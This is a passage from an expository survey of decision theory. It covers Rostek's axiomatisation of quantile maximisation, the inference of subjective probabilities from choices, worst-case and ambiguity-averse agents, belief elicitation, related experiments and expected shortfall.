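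The central axiom, *Pivotal Monotonicity*, expresses this behaviour without using probabilities. It requires that for every act there is a non-null event E, on which the act yields a single outcome x, with the following property. Suppose one version of the act keeps x on E and another replaces it with any outcome y. In each version, the states where the original act gave something better than x can have any outcomes at least as good as the one on E, and the states where it gave something worse can have any outcomes no better than the one on E. The agent then weakly prefers the version with x to the version with y exactly when it weakly prefers x to y.

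The agent therefore finds every act as good as one of that act's possible outcomes. Someone who maximises expected utility usually values an even chance of 0 or 100 somewhere in between, but a quantile maximiser values it at 0 or at 100. The axiom does not specify which event is pivotal in a given act, or how the pivotal events of different acts are related. The number τ appears only at the end of the proof, after the probabilities.

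*Comparative Probability* concerns two disjoint events, E and F, and two outcomes, one better than the other. Suppose that, given certain outcomes in all other states, the agent strictly prefers having the better outcome on E and the worse on F to the reverse. The axiom requires that changing those other outcomes never makes the agent strictly prefer the reverse. The change may make the agent indifferent, which Savage's sure-thing principle would not allow.

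*Event Continuity* replaces Savage's P6. If Ann would rather have a loss on F than a loss on E, the observer must be able to divide the states into finitely many cells so that adding any one of them to F leaves her preference unchanged. A quantile maximiser with finely divisible probabilities meets this condition. Her strict preference means that p(F) is below τ and p(E) is at least τ, so adding a small enough cell to F keeps its probability below τ. Savage's axiom also requires the preference to hold when a small cell is removed from E, which is not always true for a quantile maximiser.

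The other two axioms, ordering and non-triviality, are Savage's. His P4, which requires the choice of bet not to depend on the prize, follows from the new set of axioms.

### Adding the same event to both sides

To compare two unlikely events, the observer picks a third event that overlaps neither and adds it to both. Rostek gives the example of an agent that maximises the median and believes that E has probability 0.3 and F has 0.2. A loss on either event alone leaves the median at the good outcome, so the agent is indifferent between the two losses. Adding a third event G with probability 0.25 gives "E or G" probability 0.55 and "F or G" 0.45. Only the first reaches one half, so only a loss on "E or G" lowers the median. The agent therefore strictly prefers a loss on "F or G", and the observer can infer that it thinks E is more likely than F.

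The same method works for rare catastrophes. Suppose Ann has τ = 0.05 and assigns a probability of 1% to a factory fire, 0.1% to an earthquake and 4.5% to a long strike. She also believes no two will happen together.

| Ann loses 1,000 in the event of | Probability | 5% quantile of the act |
|---|---|---|
| a fire | 1% | 100 |
| an earthquake | 0.1% | 100 |
| a fire or a strike | 5.5% | −1,000 |
| an earthquake or a strike | 4.6% | 100 |

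She is indifferent between the first two acts and strictly prefers the fourth to the third. Since the strike is common to both, her preference must come from the fire being more likely than the earthquake.

These acts still have two outcomes, like Savage's bets, but the observer interprets them differently. The observer infers the likelihood of a fire from whether adding the fire to another event matters to Ann, not from how much she dislikes a loss on the fire alone.

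A third event separates the fire from the earthquake exactly when its probability is at least 4% and less than 4.9%. If the strike had probability 3%, neither union would reach 5%, and if it had 6%, both would, so Ann would be indifferent in either case. The width of this window, 0.9 percentage points, is the difference between the probabilities of the fire and the earthquake. For two catastrophes with probabilities of one and two in a million, the window is only one in a million wide.

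The observer does not need to know any of these probabilities in advance. They can start with a small third event and enlarge it in fine steps until Ann begins to mind one of the two losses. That loss must be the one containing the more likely event. Comparative Probability guarantees that no other third event would give the opposite answer.

The size of the loss makes no difference, so an observer could learn how likely Ann thinks an earthquake is by offering her acts that risk only a dollar. This works only if she uses the same τ for a dollar as for a disaster, as the axioms imply.

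### From comparisons to numbers

Adding a third event does not help to compare events that each have a probability of 5% or more, because Ann already minds a loss on either one. Rostek therefore makes the first comparisons only among "small" events. When τ is below one half, these are the events less likely than τ. When τ is above one half, they are the events less likely than 1 − τ, because with larger events there may be too little probability left outside the two for a suitable third event. The observer compares larger events by dividing them into small ones. One event is likelier than another if both can be divided into the same number of small pieces and the pieces paired so that each piece of the first is likelier than its partner from the second.

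The observer can find both τ and the probability of a fire by counting equally likely events, much as in Savage's proof, without assuming either value. Let T be an event such that Ann minds a loss on T but would stop minding if any non-null piece of T were taken away. The probability of T is then exactly τ. If the whole world divides into twenty events, each as likely as T, then τ must be 1/20. If T divides into five parts, each as likely as the fire, then the probability of a fire must be 1%.

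Counting cells seldom gives τ exactly, so the proof narrows the range by repeatedly halving the cells. At each stage the cells are equally likely, and the proof assigns the bad outcome to one more cell at a time until the agent's valuation drops. With 128 cells, Ann's valuation drops at the seventh, so τ lies between 6/128 and 7/128, or 4.7% and 5.5%. With 1,024 cells, it drops at the 52nd, so τ lies between 4.98% and 5.08%.

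The first of two theorems concerns an agent that satisfies the five axioms and whose preferences are not *extreme*, meaning that the pivotal outcome is neither always the worst in the act nor always the best. Such an agent is *probabilistically sophisticated* with respect to exactly one finitely additive probability. Being probabilistically sophisticated means being indifferent between any two acts that give each outcome the same probability, whatever rule the agent uses to rank the resulting lotteries. The probability is also convex-ranged, which means that any event with probability 0.1, for instance, has parts with every probability from 0 to 0.1.

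According to the second theorem, an agent satisfies the five axioms if and only if it maximises a quantile. The value of τ is unique, and so is the probability when τ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Utility is unique only up to order, so any utility function that ranks the outcomes the same way fits the choices equally well. An observer therefore learns as much about the agent's beliefs as Savage's method would reveal for an expected utility maximiser, but much less about its desires.

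The method does not need utilities, or outcomes that numbers can represent. Rostek points out that it applies even to agents with lexicographic preferences, who care about one feature of an outcome above all and use a second only to break ties. The method needs only two outcomes, whereas Ramsey's needed outcomes at every level of value.

The theorems hold for any positive τ, but the comparisons become harder as τ shrinks. If Ann used τ = 0.000001, the observer would have to build the whole scale from events less likely than one in a million. At τ = 0 the method fails, because a loss on any non-null event already counts in full, so no third event can show which of two such events is more likely.

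### Without Comparative Probability

Suppose Ann minds a loss on "flood or storm" but not on "strike or storm". Since both include the storm, this suggests that she finds the flood more likely than the strike. Suppose she also minds a loss on "strike or fuel shortage" but not on "flood or fuel shortage". This suggests the reverse. If no two of these events can happen together, no probability fits both patterns, and together they violate Comparative Probability.

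Ann might still follow a looser quantile rule. Rostek proves in the 2007 version of her article that the other four axioms are equivalent to maximising a quantile with a capacity in place of a probability. A capacity is a measure of likelihood that never falls as an event grows but need not be additive. It could put "flood or storm" and "strike or fuel shortage" above the threshold and the other two unions below it.

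The 2007 theorem also describes τ as unique, but a footnote adds that τ and the set of capacities are unique as a pair. For example, an agent might have an ordinary probability p and τ = 0.05. Squaring p(E) for every event E gives a capacity that reaches 0.0025 exactly when p(E) reaches 0.05, so an agent that uses the squares with τ = 0.0025 makes all the same choices. An observer who no longer assumes that beliefs add therefore cannot tell a 5% threshold from a 0.25% one, and cannot determine how likely the agent thinks a fire is.

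Comparative Probability is therefore worth testing separately. Rostek suggests using it to check whether the expectations that people report in surveys are additive.

### Three states are too few

Uniqueness depends on Event Continuity, which can hold only in a world with infinitely many states. Suppose instead that there are just three: a calm year, a recession and a crash. Ann assigns them probabilities of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02 and uses τ = 0.05. Ben assigns them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and uses τ = 0.35.

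| Loss on | Ann's probability | Does she mind? | Ben's probability | Does he mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm year | 0.94 | yes | 0.40 | yes |
| recession | 0.04 | no | 0.30 | no |
| crash | 0.02 | no | 0.30 | no |
| recession or crash | 0.06 | yes | 0.60 | yes |
| calm year or recession | 0.98 | yes | 0.70 | yes |
| calm year or crash | 0.96 | yes | 0.70 | yes |

The same events reach the threshold for both of them, and this fixes all their choices, not only those between acts with two outcomes. If an act pays x in a calm year, y in a recession and z in a crash, each of them values it at

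min(x, max(y, z)).

For example, Ann and Ben both assign a value of 5 to an act that pays 100 in a calm year, −1,000 in a recession and 5 in a crash. Ann reaches 5%, and Ben 35%, only after counting both the recession and the crash. No choice among acts in this world would distinguish someone almost sure of a calm year from someone who thinks it less likely than not.

An observer who knows only that the agent maximises some quantile can infer very little from this formula. The threshold τ must be higher than the probability of a recession and that of a crash, but no higher than either the sum of the two or the probability of a calm year. Some τ meets these conditions whenever the calm year is the most likely state and the other two have positive probability, so the probability of a calm year could be anything from just over a third to just under 1. If the observer also knows that τ is 0.05,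 the range shrinks to between 0.90 and 0.95. They still cannot tell whether the agent thinks a recession is more likely than a crash, because the only possible third event is the calm year, and adding it makes the agent mind both losses.

More states narrow the range of probabilities that fit the agent's choices, but not to a single one, even if the states are all equally likely. Under expected utility, Abdellaoui and Wakker showed that equally likely states can be enough to identify the probabilities. With ten equally likely states, a quantile maximiser with τ = 0.25 minds a loss on any three states but not on any two. If it instead gave one state a probability of 0.11, another 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each, any two would still total at most 0.21 and any three at least 0.29, so its choices would not change.

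*A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) lists as an advantage of quantile preferences that they separate tastes from beliefs. In a small world this separation fails, because a different τ can compensate for different beliefs. A randomising device, such as a coin that the agent regards as fair and independent of everything else, can add the events needed to tell them apart.

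### Other derivations of belief

Before Rostek, Machina and Schmeidler had derived probabilities from the choices of agents that violate expected utility, introducing probabilistic sophistication in 1992. They dropped the sure-thing principle and strengthened P4. Under their version, an agent that weakly prefers having the better of two outcomes on E rather than F must keep that preference when the two outcomes change, or when the outcomes in the other states change.

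That condition is too strong for quantile maximisers. In an example from the 2007 version of Rostek's article, an agent with τ = 1/3 gives E a probability just over a third, F just under a third and G exactly a third. Suppose G pays 5. The agent prefers 2 on E and 1 on F to the reverse, because the probability of getting only 1 is then just below the threshold. If G pays 0, both acts are worth 0 and the agent is indifferent. Under Machina and Schmeidler's condition, the indifference would imply that E and F are equally likely, while the strict preference would imply that they are not. Comparative Probability permits this pattern because the agent's preference gives way to indifference but never reverses. Grant relaxed Savage's requirement of stable tastes in 1995, but he kept a continuity condition that quantile maximisers also violate.

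In 2006, Chew and Sagi took a different approach, based on indifference. They call two disjoint events *exchangeable* if the agent doesn't mind swapping the outcomes on them, whatever those outcomes are and whatever happens if neither event occurs. An event is then at least as likely as a second, disjoint event if part of the first is exchangeable with the second. For example, if Ann treats a fire that starts in the paint store as exchangeable with an earthquake, then she considers a fire at least as likely as an earthquake.

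This approach needs neither monotonic nor continuous preferences, and Rostek writes that it could in principle be used for any τ strictly between 0 and 1. For a low τ, however, exchangeable events are not always equally likely. If Ann gives two disjoint events probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the worse outcome covers far more than 5% of cases whichever event carries it, so swapping the outcomes never changes her valuation. The events are therefore exchangeable, although one is a third likelier than the other. The observer would have to confine the method to small events, as Rostek does in her own method. Even that is not enough in the three-state world, where Ann treats the recession and the crash as exchangeable but believes that one is twice as likely as the other.

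Rostek's argument for her method is that it infers "more likely than" from strict preferences. Chew and Sagi's relation uses only indifference, and they need an axiom stating that suitable exchangeable events exist.

### Axioms that take the probability as given

Several other theorems characterise quantile rules without recovering anyone's beliefs. Charles Manski first studied quantile maximisation as a theory of choice in 1988. According to *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026), Chambers later axiomatised quantiles as functions of probability distributions, in 2009, whereas Rostek axiomatised the preferences of quantile maximisers. Chambers started from distributions over outcomes, and so assumed the probabilities.

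He used three conditions: the value of a distribution must respect stochastic dominance, satisfy a form of continuity, and follow any continuous, strictly increasing change of scale. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, showed that a slightly stronger version of the third condition is enough on its own. It requires that if every outcome x becomes φ(x), where φ is continuous and never decreasing, then the value v of the distribution becomes φ(v).

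The mean fails this test. An even chance of 0 or 100 has a mean of 50. The rescaling φ(x) = x²/100 leaves 0 and 100 unchanged, so the mean of the new distribution is still 50, not φ(50) = 25. The 5% quantile passes in this example, because it is 0 before and after the rescaling and φ(0) = 0. Only quantiles pass for every such φ and every distribution.

Fadina and colleagues also prove a version for preferences, in which their definition of a "quantile maximiser" even includes agents that minimise a quantile and agents that are indifferent between everything. Both of their results assume that the agent treats two acts alike if they have the same distribution under a specified probability. This is probabilistic sophistication, which Rostek had to derive. An observer could use such a theorem to test whether someone with known beliefs maximises a quantile, but not to discover those beliefs.

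*Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (Chambers, Miller and colleagues, 2025) also starts from distributions. It characterises a wider family, the Λ-quantiles, in which the threshold probability can vary with the level of outcome instead of staying fixed at τ. An agent of this kind might apply a different threshold to losing a million dollars than to losing one, so an observer could not safely infer its threshold for disasters from its choices over small stakes.

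De Castro and Galvao's 2022 axioms are closer to Rostek's because they do not specify a probability in advance. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) says the axioms cover dynamic choices as well as one-off ones. Fadina and colleagues describe de Castro and Galvao's setting as a finite set of states in the Anscombe-Aumann tradition, where acts yield lotteries with known chances instead of simple outcomes.

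### Do people maximise quantiles?

In *Do People Maximize Quantiles?*, de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020) report what they believe to be the first experiment on how common quantile maximisation is. In the first part, each participant made 242 choices between pairs of lotteries with stated probabilities. One type of task offered lottery A, which pays 6 or 10, against lottery B, which pays 2 or 16. If the lower prize has a 30% chance in A and 10% in B, a quantile maximiser picks A when τ is at most 0.1 and B when it is higher. By varying the chances, the experimenters could locate each person's τ.

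They then fitted a quantile model and an expected utility model to each participant's choices and compared how well each predicted those choices. The quantile model did better for 30% to 50% of participants, depending on the criterion. The published version, *Do people maximize quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, *Games and Economic Behavior*), gives a range of 32% to 55%.

In the second part, participants chose one of six rules for a bot to follow in making a series of lottery choices for them. Three rules maximised expected utility and three maximised a quantile. The share who chose quantile rules was again between 30% and 50%, and measuring it required no statistical model of the participants' errors.

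The first comparison was a limited test because its expected utility model allowed only utility functions of the form x^γ, with an average estimate for γ of 0.87. A participant with a differently shaped utility function could therefore count as a quantile maximiser because the quantile model fitted less badly. The rules people chose for the bot are better evidence that they find quantiles attractive, though people who choose a rule from a short menu may not use it unprompted.

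Few of these participants seem to have been guarding against catastrophe. The average estimate of τ was 0.42, and about 80% of the estimates lay between 0.3 and 0.6. On average, the estimates were lower for women than for men. Raising the stakes modestly made participants look more risk-averse under the expected utility model but left the estimates of τ unchanged, as the theory predicts.

In a later experiment on investments, De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on portfolio selection*, asked 71 students at the University of Arizona to divide money between two assets in each of 90 tasks. Each risky asset was equally likely to pay any amount within a stated range. The researchers compared the quantile model with the mean-variance model, in which investors trade off average return against variance. The results favoured the mean-variance model when grouped by participant,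 but generally favoured the quantile model when grouped by task. Participants behaved more like quantile maximisers when one asset was plainly better, such as a payoff between 0 and 20 against one between 0 and 2. When the ranges were more alike, such as 0 to 20 against 0 to 16, they tended to spread their money, even though the first asset still dominates.

One task paired a sure payoff of 2 with a risky payoff between 0 and 20. The τ-quantile of the risky asset is 20τ, so a quantile maximiser puts everything into the safe asset if τ is below 0.1 and everything into the risky one if τ is above it. Most participants put some of their money, but less than a quarter of it, into the safe asset. De Castro and colleagues consider this closer to the quantile prediction than to the mean-variance one, but only for someone with a τ above 0.1, since an investor who maximised the 5% quantile would have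 put everything into the safe asset.

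## Worst-case agents: choices that reveal only what is thought possible

A worst-case agent, the quantile maximiser with τ = 0, satisfies all five of Rostek's axioms, but its choices do not determine a unique probability. They show which events it treats as impossible, but not how likely it considers the others.

Suppose Ann, who gives a factory fire a probability of 1% and an earthquake 0.1%, becomes a worst-case agent. An act that loses 1,000 in a fire and an act that loses 1,000 in an earthquake both have a worst outcome of −1,000, so she is indifferent between them. She would still be indifferent if she gave the fire a probability of 40% and the earthquake one in a billion.

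### Why a third event cannot break the tie

For τ strictly between 0 and 1, an observer can break a tie of this kind by adding the same event to both sides, but this never works at τ = 0. Let G be any event that overlaps neither the fire nor the earthquake. Whether Ann loses 1,000 on "fire or G" or on "earthquake or G", her worst outcome is −1,000, because a fire and an earthquake are each possible. Bets with gains don't break the tie either. A bet that pays 100 on "fire or G" and nothing otherwise pays nothing in an earthquake, and the same bet on "earthquake or G" pays nothing in a fire, so both are worth 0 to her.

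Rostek proves the more general result that a worst-case agent is indifferent to swapping the outcomes on any two disjoint non-null events, whatever the outcomes elsewhere. It strictly ranks only nested events. To compare "fire" with "fire or earthquake", the observer adds every state with neither a fire nor an earthquake to both events. A bet on the larger event then wins for certain and is worth 100, while a bet on the smaller one still loses in an earthquake and is worth 0. But this preference depends only on whether Ann thinks an earthquake is possible, so it could have been predicted from a list of her null events.

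By part B of Rostek's first theorem, the measures of likelihood that fit such choices form a large set of capacities. Each gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and rises strictly whenever an event grows by a non-null part. A capacity in the set need not resemble a probability. One of Rostek's examples gives at most 0.9 to every event that might fail to happen, then jumps to 1 for events that are certain. The set also includes Ann's actual probability and every other finely divisible probability with the same null events.

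### A definition that lets too much through

The worst-case agent counts as probabilistically sophisticated under the usual definition, since two acts with the same distribution have the same worst outcome. Rostek argues that this makes the definition too weak. The agent meets the definition for every capacity in the set, and would meet it even if it judged each act by a different capacity. It also treats all possible events as interchangeable, whereas someone who relied on probabilities would treat only equally likely events that way.

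She suggests requiring the measure to be both additive and unique. Uniqueness is the requirement that excludes worst-case agents, because some additive probability always fits their choices. Among quantile maximisers, it excludes only those with τ = 0 or τ = 1. It also seems the right requirement for inferring beliefs, because finding a probability compatible with an agent's choices is of little use if almost any other would be compatible too.

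### Two cautious agents that reveal everything

Two other rules sound much like this one but reveal a complete probability when events are finely divisible.

An agent that minimises the probability of catastrophe follows Roy's rule, which is the same as maximising expected utility with utility 0 for a catastrophe and 1 for everything else. An act that leads to catastrophe exactly when E happens has expected utility 1 − p(E). The agent therefore weakly prefers this act to one that leads to catastrophe exactly when F happens if and only if p(E) ≤ p(F). An observer can use such choices to rank all events by their probability for the agent, and can then count equally likely cells, as Savage did.

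Another agent compares acts by their worst outcomes first and breaks ties by how probable those outcomes are. It might have to choose between an act that loses 1,000 if E occurs and one that loses 1,000 if F occurs, where each pays 100 otherwise.

- If both events are possible, the worst outcomes tie at −1,000, and the agent prefers the loss on the less likely event.
- If only one is possible, the agent prefers the loss on the impossible event, which has probability 0.
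- If neither is possible, both acts pay 100 for certain and the agent is indifferent.

In every case, the agent considers taking the loss on E at least as good as taking it on F exactly when p(E) ≤ p(F), so only one probability function fits its preferences. This agent violates the same three of Savage's axioms as the plain worst-case agent, but its ranking of two-prize bets meets all of Neth's conditions.

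Suppose a catastrophe is any loss above 500, and each act below pays 100 if its disaster does not happen. Two choices distinguish the three agents.

| Choice | Worst outcome only | Probability of catastrophe | Worst outcome, then its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1,000 in a fire (1%) or 1,000 in an earthquake (0.1%) | indifferent | earthquake | earthquake |
| Lose 900 in a fire (1%) or 1,000 in an earthquake (0.1%) | fire | earthquake | fire |

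The tie-breaking agent reveals its probabilities only when the worst outcomes of two acts are exactly equal. An observer who designs the acts can create such ties, but one who only watches the agent choose among investments might never see one, and would then learn no more than from the plain worst-case agent.

### Betting on an urn with unknown odds

An agent can also be cautious about the probabilities themselves. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people choose in a deliberate, orderly way, yet nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from their choices, "even approximately or qualitatively".

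Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* describes an urn that holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or green in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or green" to a bet on "red or green". In each case they choose the bet whose odds they know. No single probability p fits both preferences, because the first requires p(red) > p(black), while the second requires p(black) + p(green) > p(red) + p(green), and so p(black) > p(red).

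Adding the same colour to two bets can turn a quantile maximiser's indifference between them into a strict preference, but here it reverses a strict preference. That reversal violates Rostek's Comparative Probability axiom, so no quantile maximiser with a single probability would choose this way either.

The pattern is also hard to dismiss as a slip. In Ellsberg's account, which Kopylov quotes, some of his colleagues kept to Savage's axioms, some broke them "cheerfully", and others, including Savage himself, broke them "sadly but persistently".

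### The lowest expected utility over a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule that accounts for these choices. The agent has a set C of probabilities, or *priors*, instead of one. It works out an act's expected utility under each prior in the set and scores the act by the lowest result:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Suppose Ann's priors all give red a probability of 1/3, but the probability they give black ranges from 0 to 2/3. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, she scores the four bets as follows.

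| Bet on | Chance of winning, across her priors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| black or green | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red or green | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |

She prefers red to black and "black or green" to "red or green". A narrower set would give the same two preferences, as long as it included probabilities for black both below and above 1/3.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule for acts whose outcomes are lotteries with known chances. Besides ordering, continuity, monotonicity and non-triviality, they use two less familiar axioms. *Certainty independence* says that a preference between two acts stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same constant act. *Uncertainty aversion* says that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. Ann, for example, values a bet on black and a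 bet on green at 0 each. If a fair coin decides which of the two she gets, her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so she prefers the coin toss to either bet alone. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren later gave axioms for the same rule with Savage's acts, which don't need lotteries as outcomes.

Only one closed and convex set of priors fits the agent's choices, and utility is unique up to scale and origin. The proof is by contradiction. If two different sets fit, some prior would belong to one but not the other, and some act f would have a lowest expected utility of, say, 0.3 under the first set and 0.4 under the second. An agent with the first set would be indifferent between f and a lottery with utility 0.3, while an agent with the second would strictly prefer f, so the two sets cannot fit the same choices.

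The restriction to convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members, limits what an observer can learn. An agent that considered only 0.2 and 0.4 as probabilities for black would make the same choices as one that considered every probability from 0.2 to 0.4.

### Eliciting the set

An observer who can offer bets with known chances needs two measurements to find an agent's range of probabilities for a single event. Suppose Ann's priors give black a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. She values a bet on black as much as a known 20% chance of the same prize, and a bet against black as much as a known 50% chance. These *matching probabilities* sum to 0.7, which falls short of 1 by 0.3, the width of her range. An observer who offered only bets on black would conclude that she had a single probability of 0.2.

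Bose and Daripa (2016), in *Eliciting Ambiguous Beliefs Under α-Maxmin Preference*, design a procedure that makes honest reporting Ann's unique best response. She reports a lower and an upper probability for black. The experimenter draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides which report to use:

- For the lower report, the experimenter takes the smaller number, p. If p is at least as high as her report, Ann gets a lottery that wins with known chance p. Otherwise she gets the bet on black.
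- For the upper report, the experimenter takes the larger number, q. If 1 − q is at least as high as 1 minus her report, Ann gets a lottery that wins with known chance 1 − q. Otherwise she gets the bet against black.

Ann does best to report honestly, for the same reason as in a second-price auction. Suppose her lower probability for black is 0.2 but she reports 0.3. If p is then 0.25, she gets the bet on black, which is worth 0.2 to her, instead of a lottery worth 0.25. The experimenter doesn't need to know her utilities, but must toss the coin before anyone draws the ball. Otherwise Ann may see the procedure as a hedge, since an even chance of betting on black or against it wins half the time whatever the urn contains.

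Bose and Daripa also cover agents that are less than fully cautious. Such an agent scores an act by γ times its lowest expected utility plus (1 − γ) times its highest. (They write this weight as α, which is also the usual letter for the share of cases in expected shortfall.) The two matching probabilities sum to 1 − (2γ − 1)w, where w is the width of the range. An observer who knows γ can find both ends of the range from the two measurements, unless γ = ½. In that case the sum is always 1, and an agent whose range is 0 to 1 behaves exactly like one that is sure the probability is ½.

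To find γ, the observer offers a bet and tells the agent only that its chance of winning lies between two stated numbers. If Ann learns that the chance is between 0.2 and 0.6 and values the bet as much as one with a known 0.3 chance of winning, her γ must be 0.75. This assumes that she adopts the stated range as her own set of priors. If she privately thought that the chance was between 0.3 and 0.5 and was fully cautious, she would also value the bet at 0.3, and the observer would get both her caution and her beliefs wrong.

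*Eliciting beliefs* (2008) gives an algorithm for a wider class of agents, including those that weight likelihood by a capacity. The algorithm's approximations converge to the agent's true belief structure.

### Belief or caution?

The set of priors can be read as the agent's beliefs, in which case the evidence is compatible with several probabilities and the agent declines to pick one. It can also be read as only a convenient way of writing down the agent's dislike of certain bets.

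In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) explains why a representation theorem cannot decide between them. The theorem redescribes a pattern of behaviour, and we cannot formally infer what lies behind behaviour from the behaviour alone. People might make Ellsberg's choices because they feel differently about risk from different sources, or because they fail to use their probabilities coherently. Nehring also discusses the more sceptical view of Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who doubt that an agent can be unsure about the "right" prior at all, and cites Gul and Pesendorfer, who argue that the psychological stories a representation suggests are part of its value.

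Nehring himself wants to keep sets of priors as beliefs, but he looks for them in the judgements an agent declines to make. In his example, Blaise is choosing between a religious and a secular life and considers any probability of God's existence from 0 to 10% reasonable. Given his stakes, the religious life has the higher expected utility only if that probability is above 5%. Blaise therefore has no likelihood-based preference, and this lack of preference directly expresses his set of priors. If he has to choose anyway, his choice will also reflect how he deals with not knowing the probability.

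This is a sensible place to look, but it requires an agent that can sincerely report that neither option is better. An observer who sees only forced choices has to assume a value of γ, and the set of priors is unique only given that assumption. Even an agent with a single, precise probability can look as if it had a set of priors if it ranks options by expected shortfall, which is also a lowest expected value over such a set.

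When acts involve no known chances, the worst-case agent chooses like a Gilboa and Schmeidler agent whose set of priors contains every probability that gives 0 to the null events, because some prior in that set puts all its weight on the worst possible outcome. The same behaviour could therefore come from someone who has precise beliefs and ignores them, or from someone who has no idea what is likely. Their choices would differ on bets with known odds, such as a fair coin flip that pays 100 or nothing. The worst-case agent values this bet at nothing, while the Gilboa and Schmeidler agent gives it half the utility of 100 (taking the utility of nothing as 0).

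### How many people's choices fit a single probability?

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tests these models on data from an experiment by Ahn and colleagues. Each of 154 participants made 50 decisions, dividing a budget among three accounts with varying prices. Only one account would pay out. Participants knew that one particular account had a 1/3 chance of paying, but for the other two they knew only that the chances summed to 2/3. They could avoid the unknown odds by putting the same amount in both of those accounts.

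Few people are perfectly consistent over 50 decisions. The researchers therefore calculated how far they would have to shrink a participant's budgets before the choices fitted each model. A score of 0.9 means that the participant wasted up to 10% of the budget, by that model's standards. They used four models:

- *Expected utility*, with all three accounts equally likely to pay.
- *Single probability*: any rule that respects stochastic dominance when all three are equally likely. Dembo and colleagues call this probabilistic sophistication, but unlike the definition that Rostek criticises, it excludes a worst-case agent, which can be indifferent between an act and one that dominates it.
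- *Caution weight*: the rule with weight γ on the less favourable split of the unknown odds.
- *Multiple priors*: any rule that respects dominance given the known odds and treats the two uncertain accounts alike. The other three are special cases.

| Share of participants scoring above | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Single probability | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
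| Caution weight | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Multiple priors | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

The single-probability model fitted 69 participants better, the caution-weight model fitted 66 better, and the two tied for the other 19. One participant put nearly equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts almost every time. That person scored 0.66 under expected utility, 0.85 with a caution weight and 0.93 under multiple priors.

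A more permissive model always fits at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues checked whether multiple priors fit better than a single probability only because they are more flexible. They simulated participants who chose at random but whose single-probability scores matched those of the real participants. Allowing multiple priors improved the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones. Letting a single prior assign unequal probabilities to the two uncertain accounts hardly improved the fit. In a companion experiment with 168 participants who knew that all three chances were 1/3, the expected-utility scores were statistically indistinguishable from those under unknown odds.

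Hardly anyone behaved like a pure worst-case agent toward the unknown odds. The best-fitting γ was slightly above ½ for the typical participant and below 0.65 for nearly all of them, and average scores were lowest when γ was close to 0 or 1. These values need not mean that participants were only mildly cautious, because, as Dembo and colleagues point out, the weight γ and the set of priors cannot be identified separately. Someone with γ = 0.6 who considers every split of the unknown odds makes the same choices as someone who is fully cautious but sure that each uncertain account's chance is between about 0.27 and 0.40.

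## Expected shortfall: separating belief from the weight given to bad cases

An agent that ranks acts by expected shortfall makes the same choices as one that ranks them by their lowest expected value over a set of priors. A single probability P and a number α determine that set, where α is the share of cases, counted from the worst, that the agent averages over. A rare bad event E affects the agent's choices only through the ratio P(E)/α, so an observer can easily mistake caution for a belief that disaster is likely. The observer can separate caution from belief if events are finely divisible.

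### Two ways to calculate the same number

The first form of expected shortfall is the average outcome over the worst share α of cases under P. For the second, imagine replacing P with another probability Q, which may make any state more likely than it is under P, but by a factor of at most 1/α. In technical terms, the density of Q relative to P is at most 1/α. Expected shortfall is the lowest expected value that any such Q gives:

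ES_α(f) = min E_Q[f], over all Q with dQ/dP ≤ 1/α.

Ann's act A has a 97% chance of paying 100 and a 3% chance of losing 1,000. With α = 0.05, Q can multiply each probability by at most 20, so the probability of the loss can rise from 3% to 60%. That leaves 40% for the gain, and the expected value under Q is 0.6 × (−1,000) + 0.4 × 100 = −560, which equals the average of the worst 5% of cases.

Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, show why the two forms always agree. When an act's outcomes are sorted from worst to best, the cumulative probability under P first reaches α at one of them, the threshold outcome. Moving probability from a better outcome to a worse one lowers the expected value, so the most pessimistic Q multiplies the probability of every outcome before the threshold by 1/α, puts the remainder on the threshold outcome,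 and gives every later outcome zero probability. These are the same weights as in the average of the worst cases.

A similar measure is the lowest expected value conditional on any event with probability above α. It equals expected shortfall if events are finely divisible, but can differ otherwise. If A's gain and loss are the only two states, the only events with probability above 5% are the gain alone and both states together, so this measure is 67, while expected shortfall is −560.

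The most pessimistic Q depends on the act. Suppose Ann believes a factory fire has a probability of 1%. For an act that loses money only in a fire, the most pessimistic Q gives a fire a probability of 20%. For an act that gains money only in a fire, it gives a probability of zero. Someone who saw only her choices among such acts might conclude that she believes only that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 20%.

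### Weights that depend on rank

Expected shortfall also belongs to a family of rules called *rank-dependent utility*, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982. An agent of this kind sorts an act's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. It then applies a weighting function h, which never decreases and runs from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1, to the cumulative probabilities. The value of the act is

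Σᵢ [h(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − h(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)] · u(xᵢ).

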